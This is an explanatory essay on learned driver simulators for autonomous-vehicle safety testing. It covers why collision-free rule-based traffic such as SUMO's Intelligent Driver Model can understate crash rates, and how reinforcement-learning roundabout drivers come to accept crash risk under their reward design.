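# Learned Driver Simulators for Testing Autonomous Vehicles, and Why They Should Model Collisions

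## What is a learned driver simulator, and what is it used to test?

A learned driver simulator is a computer model of road traffic in which neural networks drive the cars around the autonomous vehicle being tested. The networks learn to drive from recordings of people or by trial and error. Before driving software carries passengers, autonomous vehicle companies and outside assessors run it in this simulated traffic to see how it behaves and how often it crashes.

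*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test of Autoware.Universe, a free open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware drives around a roundabout, where it has priority over cars waiting to join. Most of those cars yield, but occasionally one pulls out anyway. Autoware did not slow for an aggressive entrant until that car was already in its path, and it crashed several times as a result. Although Autoware had the right of way each time, the testers count this behaviour as a weakness because driving software should become more careful when it detects a car that shows no intention of stopping. In another roundabout, a joining car strayed slightly towards Autoware, which planned a new path around it and then froze. The freeze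 occurred only when the two cars were in one particular position relative to each other, so nobody would have thought to script it. Autoware's developers have since fixed the fault.

The *vehicle under test* is the autonomous vehicle, or just its driving software, whose safety the tester wants to measure. A *background vehicle* is any other vehicle in the simulation, regardless of what controls it. The tester needs to know only what the vehicle under test does, so its decision-making can be a black box.

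A behaviour simulator works out where each vehicle goes next, and its world can be as simple as a map with moving rectangles on it. A sensor simulator produces the camera images and lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses) that the car being tested would receive in that world. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, has a model that generates both kinds of sensor data for scenes as rare as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Liu and colleagues instead gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the crashes they recorded reflect its decisions and don't test its perception. Confusing the two kinds of simulation can be misleading. *RECAST* (2026) ran one camera-based driving program against the same three manoeuvres by another car, and the results changed with the rendering method. Whether simulated drivers should crash is a question about behaviour, however realistic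 the sensor data is.

### Three ways to move a background vehicle

The simplest method is to replay a recording, with each background vehicle following the track that a real one took. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built this way, lists the advantages: the trajectories are real, and the test is cheap and repeatable. But the replayed vehicles cannot react when the vehicle under test does something that the car it replaces did not. If it brakes earlier, the car behind drives into it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the method to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

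*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how replay performs when the autonomous vehicle departs from its recorded path. The researchers took 2,636 nine-second scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They kept the first second unchanged, then gave the vehicle a different feasible path for the other eight. With everyone else on replay, the vehicle collided with at least one other car in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had chosen scenes and paths that would cause conflict, so the 83% doesn't show how often replay fails in ordinary use, but a reasonable driver could have avoided these conflicts. Replay produced 0.98 at-fault background vehicles per scene, compared with about 0.14 for the best learned drivers.

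The remedy is *closed-loop simulation*, in which every vehicle reacts at each step to what the others have just done. The driving software computes its next move from the current scene, and the traffic model uses the same scene to compute how the background vehicles move. The simulator then advances the clock, typically by a tenth of a second, and repeats the process.

Some researchers still use replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic to train its software but recorded traffic to score it, because a bad score among reactive cars might be the traffic model's fault. That concern is valid for every simulator with learned drivers. But replay can also distort scores, because recorded cars don't react to the vehicle under test. It is a reasonable substitute only as long as that vehicle stays close to the recorded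 path.

The older way to make simulated traffic react is with hand-written rules, usually the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and its distance to the car in front. Waymax, a research simulator from Waymo, offers it as the built-in alternative to replay. Background vehicles keep to their recorded routes, and the formula adjusts their speed. Such rules are predictable and need little computation. But a safety test depends on the habits of individual drivers, and Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that traffic engineers designed these rules to reproduce congestion and flow, where those habits largely average out.

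The third option is a *learned driver model*, a program, usually a neural network, that learned to drive from data or practice. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice matters by scoring the same planners (the part of the driving software that chooses a path) first among rule-based cars and then among learned ones. The score combines collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress, and higher is better. The results below are for a set of difficult scenes.

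| What drove the vehicle under test | Score in rule-based traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned corrections) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| The recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The ranking reverses with learned traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had scored well because the earlier traffic was simple and rule-bound. This is plausible, since PDM-Closed contains the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls the rule-based traffic. The rule-based cars also kept rigidly to the middle of the lane at junctions, even when this took them into the path of the vehicle under test. But the learned traffic may favor Diffusion-Planner, which uses the same family of neural network as the learned background vehicles.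 The human drive has an advantage too, because only the cars most involved with the vehicle under test have learned drivers and the rest replay the original recording. The table therefore shows that test results depend on the surrounding traffic, but not which kind of traffic is more realistic.

### How a driver model learns

*Imitation learning* trains a model to copy people. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data are N pairs, each made up of a situation s that a human driver faced and the action a that the driver took. Training adjusts the model π to make its average error as small as possible:

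(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's action lies from the human's. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, credit the method with simplicity and scale, and point to a basic weakness. The model learns only from situations that human drivers got into. One small mistake puts it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. The scenes of Zhang and colleagues make this visible. TrajTok, a leading imitation model, had 0.01 at-fault collisions with the autonomous vehicle per scene when it controlled every car, that vehicle included. When the autonomous vehicle went its own way, the figure was 0.14. Dangerous situations are also scarce in recordings of everyday driving, so the model has least to copy where a safety test needs it most.

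*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error instead. The model drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at each step, for instance a positive one for progress and a negative one for a collision. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total,

J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This needs no human examples, and the learner has to live with the consequences of its own errors, so it gets practice in the awkward positions that an imitator never sees. The price is that someone has to write the reward. As Rahmani and colleagues note, a simple one can lead to behaviour that nobody intended, and a complicated one is hard to tune. Nor does a reward for progress and safety give the model any particular reason to drive like a person. Developers therefore often combine the methods and start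 from imitation.

### From crashes to a crash rate

A *crash rate* is a number of crashes divided by an amount of driving, and it means little without its unit. Suppose that testers run a simulation n times and the vehicle under test crashes in m of the runs. The plain Monte Carlo estimate, so called because it relies on repeated random draws, is

crash rate ≈ m/n, in crashes per run.

Three crashes in 10,000 runs is a rate of 0.0003 crashes per run. If each run covers half a mile, the runs total 5,000 miles, so the rate is 0.0006 crashes per mile.

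The arithmetic is trivial, but it rests on a demanding condition: the runs must be random draws from the traffic that the vehicle will meet on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, spell out what this involves. They describe a run, x, by its starting state s(0) and by the actions u(k) that the background vehicles take at each step k. The probability of the run is then

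P(x) = P(s(0)) × P(u(0)|s(0)) × P(u(1)|s(1)) × …

Every factor after the first is the probability that the simulated drivers act in a certain way in a certain situation. These probabilities all come from the driver model, so errors in the model cause errors in the estimated crash rate.

Suppose the vehicle under test crashes once in every 1,000 encounters with a driver who barges into a roundabout, and never otherwise. If one entrant in 100 barges in on real roads, the true rate is one crash per 100,000 entrants. A simulator in which only one entrant in 1,000 does so would give a rate of one per million, and more runs would only bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure. Yan and colleagues describe a subtler error, in which an autonomous vehicle follows a human driver. If the simulated leader's speed varies slightly less than a real driver's, a small error in the gap between the cars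 grows over many steps, and the simulation produces too few accidents. They call for a *naturalistic driving environment*, meaning simulated traffic in which each kind of behaviour occurs as often as it does in recorded human driving.

A failure rate from hand-picked cases does not measure crashes per mile, which also depend on how often those cases come up. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted car join a roundabout in front of Autoware at speeds and distances they chose to span low to high risk. Autoware collided in 46% of these cases, which is strong evidence that it handles the situation badly.

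Judging a crash rate requires a human rate for comparison. Liu and colleagues use 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, or one crash in about 333,000 miles, from Michigan crash data for 2016–2021. This is close to the official 2021 rate in Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *2021 At-a-Glance*, which is 292.15 crashes per 100 million vehicle miles, or 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. The state's total mileage and number of licensed drivers, from the same page, work out to about 13,300 miles per driver per year, so an average driver would take about 25 years to drive 333,000 miles. Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles.

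The benchmark's limits don't matter for a system that is 1,000 times worse, but they would matter a good deal for one said to be 30% better. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code*, drivers must report a crash if it injures or kills someone or does at least $1,000 of apparent damage, whereas a simulator typically registers a collision whenever the outlines of two cars overlap, however gently they touch. Most reported crashes are also minor. Of the 282,640 that the State of Michigan lists for 2021, 229,906 damaged only property. The official rate also counts a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it involves two drivers, so the average driver is in a crash more often than once in 333,000 miles.

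At one crash in 333,000 miles, the plain estimate also needs an enormous amount of simulated driving before m is nonzero. Testers therefore use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous encounters more frequent and then correct the result for the increase. Liu and colleagues obtained their figure for Autoware this way.

### Training software and validating it

Developers use the same simulators to train driving software and to validate it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both uses. In training, the company's driving software learns in the simulator by reinforcement learning, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions. In validation, engineers test a changed version of the software in the simulator before using it on the road.

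Simulated traffic used for training only has to provide useful experience. It can be far more dangerous than real traffic, and even obviously unrealistic. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains its software among replayed cars that cannot react, because its reward compares the software's path with the human driver's, and that comparison would be meaningless if the other cars responded. Background vehicles that crash or nearly crash are useful in training if the software learns to avoid them. However, the software may become too cautious by learning to guard against things that people never do, which a later test can detect.

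After validation, the only remaining test is the road. When a simulator is used to measure a crash rate, its crashes have to be of the right kinds and occur about as often as real ones. A simulator with ten times too many reckless drivers might be excellent for training, but it would make a plain m/n estimate of the crash rate unreliable. Too few reckless drivers would also distort the estimate, making the software look safer than it is. Waymo says it drives tens of billions of simulated miles a week, yet it still holds that driverless operation on real roads reveals "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

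## Why can a simulator without crashes mislead a safety test?

A *collision-free simulator* uses driver rules meant to stop background vehicles from crashing, so it has no reckless drivers. Such rules are still common. Rahmani and colleagues note that SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, three popular simulators, typically move their traffic by simple rules or replay. In the nuPlan benchmark, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes it, reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model along the centre of their lanes. Its developers left pedestrians and cyclists on replay because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". But a safety test needs uncooperative behaviour. In rule-based traffic, a vehicle can look safe simply because everyone around it drives carefully.

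### How the rules prevent crashes

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model to study motorway jams. Besides the desired speed and the gap, the formula takes in the car's current speed and how fast it is closing on the car ahead:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

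Here v is the car's speed, s is the distance from its front bumper to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster it is moving than the car ahead. The desired gap, s\*, grows with speed and grows sharply when the car is closing in on the car ahead. The other symbols are fixed parameters, which Yan and colleagues fitted to recorded driving.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.8 m/s² |
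| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 37 m/s |
| δ | how acceleration tails off near the desired speed | 3 |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.3 m/s² |
| s₀ | gap at a standstill | 0.1 m |
| T | headway, the time gap the driver keeps | 0.8 s |

Suppose a car doing 30 m/s (67 mph) is 30 m behind one doing 25 m/s. Its desired gap is

s\* = 0.1 + 30 × 0.8 + (30 × 5) / (2√(0.8 × 1.3)) ≈ 97.6 m

and its acceleration is

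dv/dt = 0.8 × [1 − (30/37)³ − (97.6/30)²] ≈ −8.1 m/s²

That is about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road, and much harder than necessary. If the car in front holds its speed, the gap will take six seconds to close, and braking at Δv²/(2s), or about 0.4 m/s², would be enough to avoid a collision. The formula gives a deceleration roughly 20 times greater.

Treiber and colleagues intended this. They write that their simulated drivers "overreact in emergency situations", and the overreaction is what makes the model collision-free. The simplest case is a car approaching a stationary obstacle. To stop in time it needs steady braking of k = v²/(2s). At high approach speeds the formula brakes at about k²/b, which is more than k whenever k exceeds the comfortable level b. Differentiating k gives

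dk/dt = (vk / sb) × (b − k)

so when k is above b, it falls. However bad the situation looked at first, the braking that the car needs drops towards a comfortable level, and the car stops short of the obstacle.

The argument depends on the driver seeing the obstacle at once, never looking away and having brakes as strong as the formula requires. The formula has no term for distraction, but in the worked example, a driver who looked at a phone for six seconds would hit the car in front.

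SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator hosted by the German Aerospace Center, uses a different rule by default but also aims to prevent collisions. The rule comes from Krauß's 1998 thesis, *Microscopic Modeling of Traffic Flow: Investigation of Collision Free Vehicle Dynamics*. At each step, the rule caps a car's speed so that it can still brake safely behind the car ahead.

Neither rule guarantees that a car will avoid traffic coming from the side. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) note in *When Planners Meet Reality* that cars running the Intelligent Driver Model do not perceive vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they ignore a car that is trying to merge and then brake too hard once it is in front of them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, rule-based background cars had the lowest collision rate among themselves (0.17%, against 0.44% for the learned drivers), but they collided more often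 with the vehicle under test (2.33% against 1.45%). The term "collision-free" therefore describes how one car follows another, and is a poor description of traffic at a busy junction.

### The same vehicle in two kinds of traffic

Yan and colleagues measured how this affects the crash rate by running the same test vehicle in SUMO traffic and in traffic built from recordings, and counting the accidents in each.

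The recordings came from two University of Michigan programmes in which people drove cars fitted with sensors. Yan and colleagues kept about 8,200 hours of motorway-speed driving (20 to 40 m/s) in daylight on dry roads. They sorted the data into six situations: driving freely, following another car, and four kinds of lane change. They then counted how often drivers chose each action at every combination of speeds and distances. A simulated driver has 33 options (31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side). Ten times a second, it picks one at random, with probabilities that match the frequencies in the data.

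Copying the frequencies was not enough. A driver model that accelerates too much by only 0.01 m/s² will, if nothing corrects it, be 6 m/s too fast after ten minutes. To remove this drift, Yan and colleagues treated driving as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For a car on an open road the state is its speed. The driver model, F, fixes the probability of moving from each speed to every other speed, and these probabilities form a matrix P. If the car drives for long enough, the share of time that it spends at each speed settles down to a *stationary distribution*, π, which satisfies

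πᵀP = πᵀ

The recordings show what that distribution should be. Yan and colleagues therefore looked for the driver model closest to the measured one, F\*, whose stationary distribution matches the recorded speeds, π\*:

minimise ‖F − F\*‖ subject to πᵀP = πᵀ and π = π\*

They corrected car-following in a similar way, with the gap and the relative speed added to the state, and left the lane-change models unchanged.

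To check the result, they compared simulated speeds and gaps with recorded ones using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They also calibrated two standard car-following models in SUMO to the Michigan data to make the comparison fair.

| Simulated traffic | Distance for speed | Distance for gap |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO with the Intelligent Driver Model | 0.755 | 0.659 |
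| SUMO with the Wiedemann 99 model | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Data-driven, before correction | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Data-driven, after correction | 0.147 | 0.197 |

Both SUMO models kept cars within a narrow range of speeds and gaps, while real drivers varied much more. Before the Markov-chain correction, the data-driven traffic matched real speeds slightly less well than either SUMO model, so the improvement in speed came from that correction. Lane changes were also close to reality, at one every 4.86 km compared with one every 4.45 km on real highways.

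The vehicle under test then drove 5 million runs of 400 m, or about 1.2 million miles, in each environment. In SUMO, where the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the traffic, it had no accidents. In the data-driven traffic it had 276, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per run.

### Why more runs would not have helped

The vehicle crashed about once every 4,500 miles in the data-driven traffic, more than 70 times the human rate, but had no accidents in 5 million runs in the SUMO traffic. By a standard rule of thumb, when n runs produce no crashes, the highest crash rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Here that is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, which is below the human benchmark of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile that Liu and colleagues use. Anyone who trusted the SUMO traffic could therefore have concluded with 95% confidence that the vehicle was safer than a human driver.

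The statistics correctly describe the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs, but they don't account for errors in the simulated traffic. If the rules give a dangerous action a probability of zero, no run will include it. Another 5 million runs would have narrowed the uncertainty around the same wrong answer. Importance sampling can't help either, because these events never occur in the simulator.

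The experiment's biggest limit is that the vehicle under test did not run real driving software. Yan and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, a standard lane-changing rule, so a cautious formula was driving among other cautious formulas. The result of zero crashes applies only to that pairing. Faulty software can still crash in collision-free traffic, for instance by hitting a stopped car. But such traffic leaves out crashes that begin with another driver's mistake, like that of the driver who pulls out of a roundabout entry in front of Autoware.

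The experiment gives good reason to distrust the zero, but much less reason to trust the 276 accidents or the figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. This vehicle has never driven on a road, so there is no real crash rate to compare them with. The simulated road was a three-lane highway, every background driver followed the same model, and a lane change always took one second. Yan and colleagues limited braking in the simulation to 4 m/s², about half of what the formula gave in the worked example, which may have caused some accidents that a real car would have avoided. The simulation may also have missed accidents, because the background drivers fell back on the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL where the recordings contained no examples of a situation. Those gaps are likely to be in the rarest and most dangerous situations, so the background drivers may have been most careful where real drivers tend to crash.

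### Is crash-free traffic an easier test?

Driving software may score better among cars that never make mistakes. Hagedorn and colleagues compared 14 planners, counting the recorded human drive as one, in rule-based traffic and in traffic controlled by SMART, a neural network that learned from recordings. On the main set of 1,090 scenes, nearly every score was lower with the learned drivers, by up to 8 points out of 100. They attribute the higher scores in rule-based traffic to cars that leave large gaps and yield early. In the worked example, if the vehicle under test cuts in 30 m ahead of a faster rule-based car, that car brakes hard and the software is not penalized for the inconsiderate merge.

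In lane changes and turns, however, several planners did better with the learned drivers, because those drivers could see the planner's car coming from the next lane. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing in rule-based traffic makes planners look better at driving overall, but worse at interacting with other drivers, than they really are.

The results also depend on which learned drivers replace the rule-based ones. Peng and colleagues used the same set of hard scenes as Hagedorn and colleagues, and for most of the planners in both studies, the scores in rule-based traffic agree to within about a point or two. But switching to learned traffic raised Diffusion-Planner's score by 7 points in Peng's study and lowered it by 5 in Hagedorn's. The recorded human drive gained 17 points in Peng's study, probably because of the cars that still replayed their recorded motion, and lost 5 in Hagedorn's.

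*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model makes benchmarks artificially easy, but its own figures don't clearly support this. In 1,000 busy scenes, all five planners scored lower among rule-based cars than among drivers trained by trial and error, unless those drivers were set to be cautious. PDM, a rule-based planner, scored 24 out of 100 among rule-based cars, 34 among aggressive trained drivers and 17 among cautious ones. Part of the explanation may be that a planner scores nothing unless it reaches its destination, so slow traffic that blocks the road can lower its score as much as a crash.

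Crash-free traffic can therefore be the harder test by some measures, such as a score that falls when the vehicle gets stuck. But such a score is little help in estimating how often other drivers will crash into the vehicle.

### The case for leaving crashes out

Crashes would be a nuisance in the work these rules were designed for. Treiber and colleagues wanted to know how jams form at slip roads, hills and lane closures, and they reproduced jams from German motorways by varying a single parameter of their model. An accident in the simulation would have caused a jam of its own. They also had reason to see crashes as a fault because the main rival model avoided them only if drivers adjusted their speed in under 0.9 seconds, whereas realistic values are 10 to 40 seconds. That model's crashes came from unstable mathematics, not from human error.

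*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) makes a more serious argument for safety testing. It calls for simulated drivers that are reliable, meaning that they do what the designer intended. If one scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour, engineers have to work out each time whether the fault is in the vehicle or the simulator. Someone checking whether a software update has broken anything, or how rain affects the vehicle, is better off if the other cars behave normally and avoid crashes.

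This is a good argument against accidental crashes, but it doesn't require a crash rate of zero. Cornelisse and colleagues also want drivers for stress tests that reliably cause near misses, and they complain that unreliable drivers crash too rarely in those tests. They are asking for a collision rate that the designer can set. Collision-free traffic also doesn't always make it clear who is to blame. When one of Peng and colleagues' rule-based cars keeps rigidly to its lane and meets the vehicle under test at a junction, an engineer still has to look at the scene to see which was at fault.

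The last argument for leaving out crashes that the tested vehicle could not have avoided is that this is the easiest way to keep them from lowering its score. The alternative is to record them and exclude them from the score. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does this for replayed cars, which can hit the tested vehicle from behind, by reporting at-fault collisions separately from all collisions. Excluding blameless crashes is harder than it sounds. The score that Distelzweig and colleagues use also penalises only at-fault collisions, but any collision ends the run, and a vehicle that has not reached its destination scores zero. A vehicle that is hit halfway there through no fault of its own therefore gets the same score as one that caused the crash. Counting only at-fault crashes can also remove too much from a crash rate. It would exclude Autoware's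 roundabout crashes, in which the software had right of way but still drove badly.

### Making SUMO's drivers collide

Testers can configure SUMO to include collisions. According to its documentation page *Safety*, SUMO by default uses collisions to find faults in the driver model. It registers one whenever the gap between two cars falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 m, because the default model should never let that happen. It then moves the following car to the next road on its route, so the crash leaves no wreck or blocked lane. Testers can set SUMO to count only physical contact and to keep the cars in place for a while. They also have to switch on the check for collisions inside junctions, or SUMO will not register those.

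Other settings make the drivers less careful:

- A car can appear to brake more gently than it really does, so that the drivers behind misjudge it.
- Drivers can accept a fraction of the safe gap when they change lanes. A setting of 2 halves it.
- At junctions, drivers can run a red light for some seconds after it changes, or ignore a car that has priority with a chosen probability.
- A "driver state" device adds errors of perception. SUMO's *Driver State* gives its default awareness as 1.0, at which it has no effect, so testers have to lower the value. This matters for the Intelligent Driver Model, which in SUMO is deterministic, as Jakob (2020), in *Is imperfection (sigma) supported by IDM*, confirmed to a user on the project's mailing list.

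These settings fix the worst problem, because dangerous actions no longer have zero probability. A tester could use them to produce a driver like the one who pulled out in front of Autoware.

In SUMO, the share of drivers who barge into a roundabout is set in a configuration file, but only data on real drivers can show what that share should be. SUMO also models these mistakes crudely. Its drivers ignore a car with priority at random, with a set probability, and the only other condition is an optional limit on the other car's speed. Real drivers are more likely to do it when they are impatient or when a lorry is blocking their view.

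Some of the resulting crashes are caused by the simulation rather than by driving. With SUMO's default model, collisions can occur if a driver's headway is shorter than the simulator's time step, which is normally one second. The Michigan drivers' fitted headway was 0.8 seconds, so a tester who used that realistic value in the default model could see crashes that would disappear with a time step of 0.1 seconds. Errors in the road map and bugs in the model can also cause collisions, as Jakob (2021), in *Safety*, told another user of the mailing list. He advised watching the seconds before the collision in SUMO's graphical viewer, which is practical for a handful of crashes but very slow for several hundred.

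## How do drivers trained by trial and error come to have accidents?

In SUMO, a tester sets how often scripted drivers collide. Drivers that learn by trial and error can crash without being told to. In *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander filled a simulated roundabout with cars trained by reinforcement learning, which still crashed occasionally after training. The paper is an early statement of the idea that simulated traffic should include accidents.

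### Why the cars had to negotiate

In SUMO and VISSIM, cars entering a roundabout give way to every car already in it. People mostly do the same, but a driver who has waited a long time may edge forward to see whether the next car slows down, and a driver with priority sometimes lets someone in. Bacchiani and colleagues call this negotiation. A car with fixed yielding rules never edges forward, and it waits indefinitely if a car with priority stops to let it in.

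They wanted the simulator mainly for training manoeuvre modules, the parts of the driving software that decide when to enter a junction. A module that trains among cars that follow fixed rules gets no practice at reading or influencing other drivers. The usual alternative to training is to enter only if there is enough time even in the worst case, which they consider far too cautious for busy traffic.

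*Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari, 2020) later tested both approaches among the negotiating cars. The fixed rules let the vehicle enter only when the nearest car in the roundabout was at least a set distance away. The results are averages over light, medium and heavy traffic, with 3,000 runs of each.

| How the vehicle decided to enter | Succeeded | Crashed | Ran out of time |
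|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 25 m | 45.6% | 0.0% | 54.4% |
| Gap of at least 20 m | 73.2% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Gap of at least 15 m | 83.1% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| Gap of at least 10 m | 78.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Learned module | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

No distance worked well. The long gaps left the vehicle stuck at the entry, and the shortest one caused a crash in one run out of ten. But these rules are a weak baseline because they ignore the other car's speed. The learned module also crashed more often than the 20 m rule, so part of its gain in progress came from driving less safely.

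The simulated drivers could also have learned to negotiate from recordings of people. Bacchiani and colleagues decided against this approach, imitation learning, because collecting the data is expensive and the learned behavior is specific to the situation in which the people drove.

### What each car sees and does

The road is a copy of a real three-entry, single-lane roundabout in Parma. Each car follows a fixed path to a randomly chosen exit, and the neural network controls only its speed.

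The network's main input is a top view of the 50 × 50 m around the car, drawn at 84 × 84 pixels, so that one pixel covers about 60 cm. The view has three layers: the space where cars may drive, the vehicles (including the car itself), and the path that the car should follow. A single view shows where the other cars are but not how they are moving, so the network receives the four most recent ones. It also receives four numbers:

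- the car's speed
- its target speed, which in training was a random value between 5 and 8 m/s
- the elapsed-time ratio, meaning the share of the time limit that has gone
- the distance left to the goal, which is the end of the exit lane.

Without the distance, the cars never learned to speed up when time was short, apparently because the network could not infer from the pictures that driving faster would bring the goal closer.

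At each step the car can accelerate at 1 m/s², keep its speed, or brake at 2 m/s². Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, according to Bacchiani's doctoral thesis, *Microscopic Traffic Simulation and Maneuver Execution with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the paper.

The network processes the pictures and the numbers in separate branches. The pictures pass through two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then one ordinary layer. The numbers pass through two small ordinary layers. A further layer combines the results, and the network then outputs the probability of each of the three actions and an estimate, V, of the reward still to come. Based on the layer sizes in the thesis, the whole network has roughly 700,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

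### One network for every car

The training method is a version of A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The "actor" is the part of the network that chooses actions, and the "critic" is the part that estimates V. After a stretch of driving, the method compares what the car earned with what the critic had predicted:

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Here r is the reward at each step, n is at most 20, and γ is 0.99. Training makes an action more probable in that situation if A is positive, meaning the action went better than predicted, and less probable if A is negative.

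In ordinary A3C, several copies of the learner train in parallel and send their corrections to one central network. Each copy drives on its own copy of the road, so the learners can't learn to deal with each other. Bacchiani and colleagues instead put up to six cars on the same road, where they learn together. Each car drives with its own copy of the central network's weights. It computes corrections every 20 steps, sends them to the central network at the end of its trip, and then gets a fresh copy of the weights. Because all the cars draw their weights from the same network, a change that makes one car more likely to let others in soon spreads to the rest.

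Developers still use this arrangement, now usually called self-play, on a much larger scale. Cornelisse and colleagues train up to 64 cars per scene with one shared network. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports better results from training many cars together than from training one at a time, partly because every car in the scene supplies data.

### The reward

At each step a car receives the sum of three terms, which Bacchiani and colleagues chose by hand:

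r = r_terminal + r_danger + r_speed

| Term | When it applies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r_terminal | the car reaches its goal | +1 |
| | it crashes into another car | −1 |
| | it runs out of time | −1 |
| r_danger | it fails to yield when entering | −0.05 |
| | it follows the car in front too closely | −0.05 |
| r_speed | its speed, v, is at or below the target, v\* | 0.001 × v/v\* |
| | its speed is above the target | 0.001 − 0.03 × (v − v\*)/v\* |

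A car fails to yield if it crosses the stretch of road that a car already in the roundabout will cover in the next three seconds. A car follows too closely if the gap is less than the distance it travels in one second, unless the car in front has just cut in. At 8 m/s, these distances are 24 m and 8 m.

The speed term is small at each step, but it adds up. A car with a target speed of 8 m/s receives a reward of 0.001 per step at that speed and 0.0005 at half that speed. At 10 m/s it receives a penalty of 0.0065 per step. The penalty for one failure to yield equals the reward from 50 steps at the target speed.

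Both cars in a crash lose 1, whoever caused it, so a car with priority has a reason to brake for one that pushes in. This makes negotiation possible. The penalty for running out of time discourages cars from avoiding crashes by never moving.

### How a driver that maximises this reward can still crash

Training maximises the average total reward, and a crash is only one item in that total. Suppose a car is waiting to enter. If it goes now, it crashes with probability q. If it waits for k more decisions, it can enter with no risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that entering safely earns the +1 at once, and leave out the speed term. Going now is then worth

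(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

and waiting is worth 0.99ᵏ, because γ reduces the value of later rewards. With k = 10, waiting is worth 0.904, so going now pays whenever q is below 4.8%. If going now also costs one penalty for failing to yield, the limit is 2.3%. A driver who accepted a risk of 2% at every roundabout would crash within weeks, but under this reward it can be the best policy.

For the car to wait whenever the risk was above one in 100,000, the crash penalty would have to be about 9,600 instead of 1. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows why using such a large penalty is hard. Accidents with probability p and penalty r lower the average reward by pr. Keeping their probability to p therefore requires r to be much larger than 1/p, which for one accident in a billion drives means a penalty of well over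 a billion. But the variance of the total reward grows roughly as pr². Nearly all batches of training data then contain no accident, and in the occasional batch that does, the penalty outweighs all the other rewards, which makes learning unstable.

A car that is running out of time has even less reason to be careful. A timeout and a crash both carry a penalty of 1, so if the car can't reach its goal by waiting, any chance of getting through is worth taking. When the time limit is far off, discounting reduces this problem somewhat. A timeout 100 decisions away counts as only −0.37 now, so waiting is better than a certain crash. This effect weakens as the time limit approaches, which is why the elapsed-time input can be used to control how aggressively the car drives.

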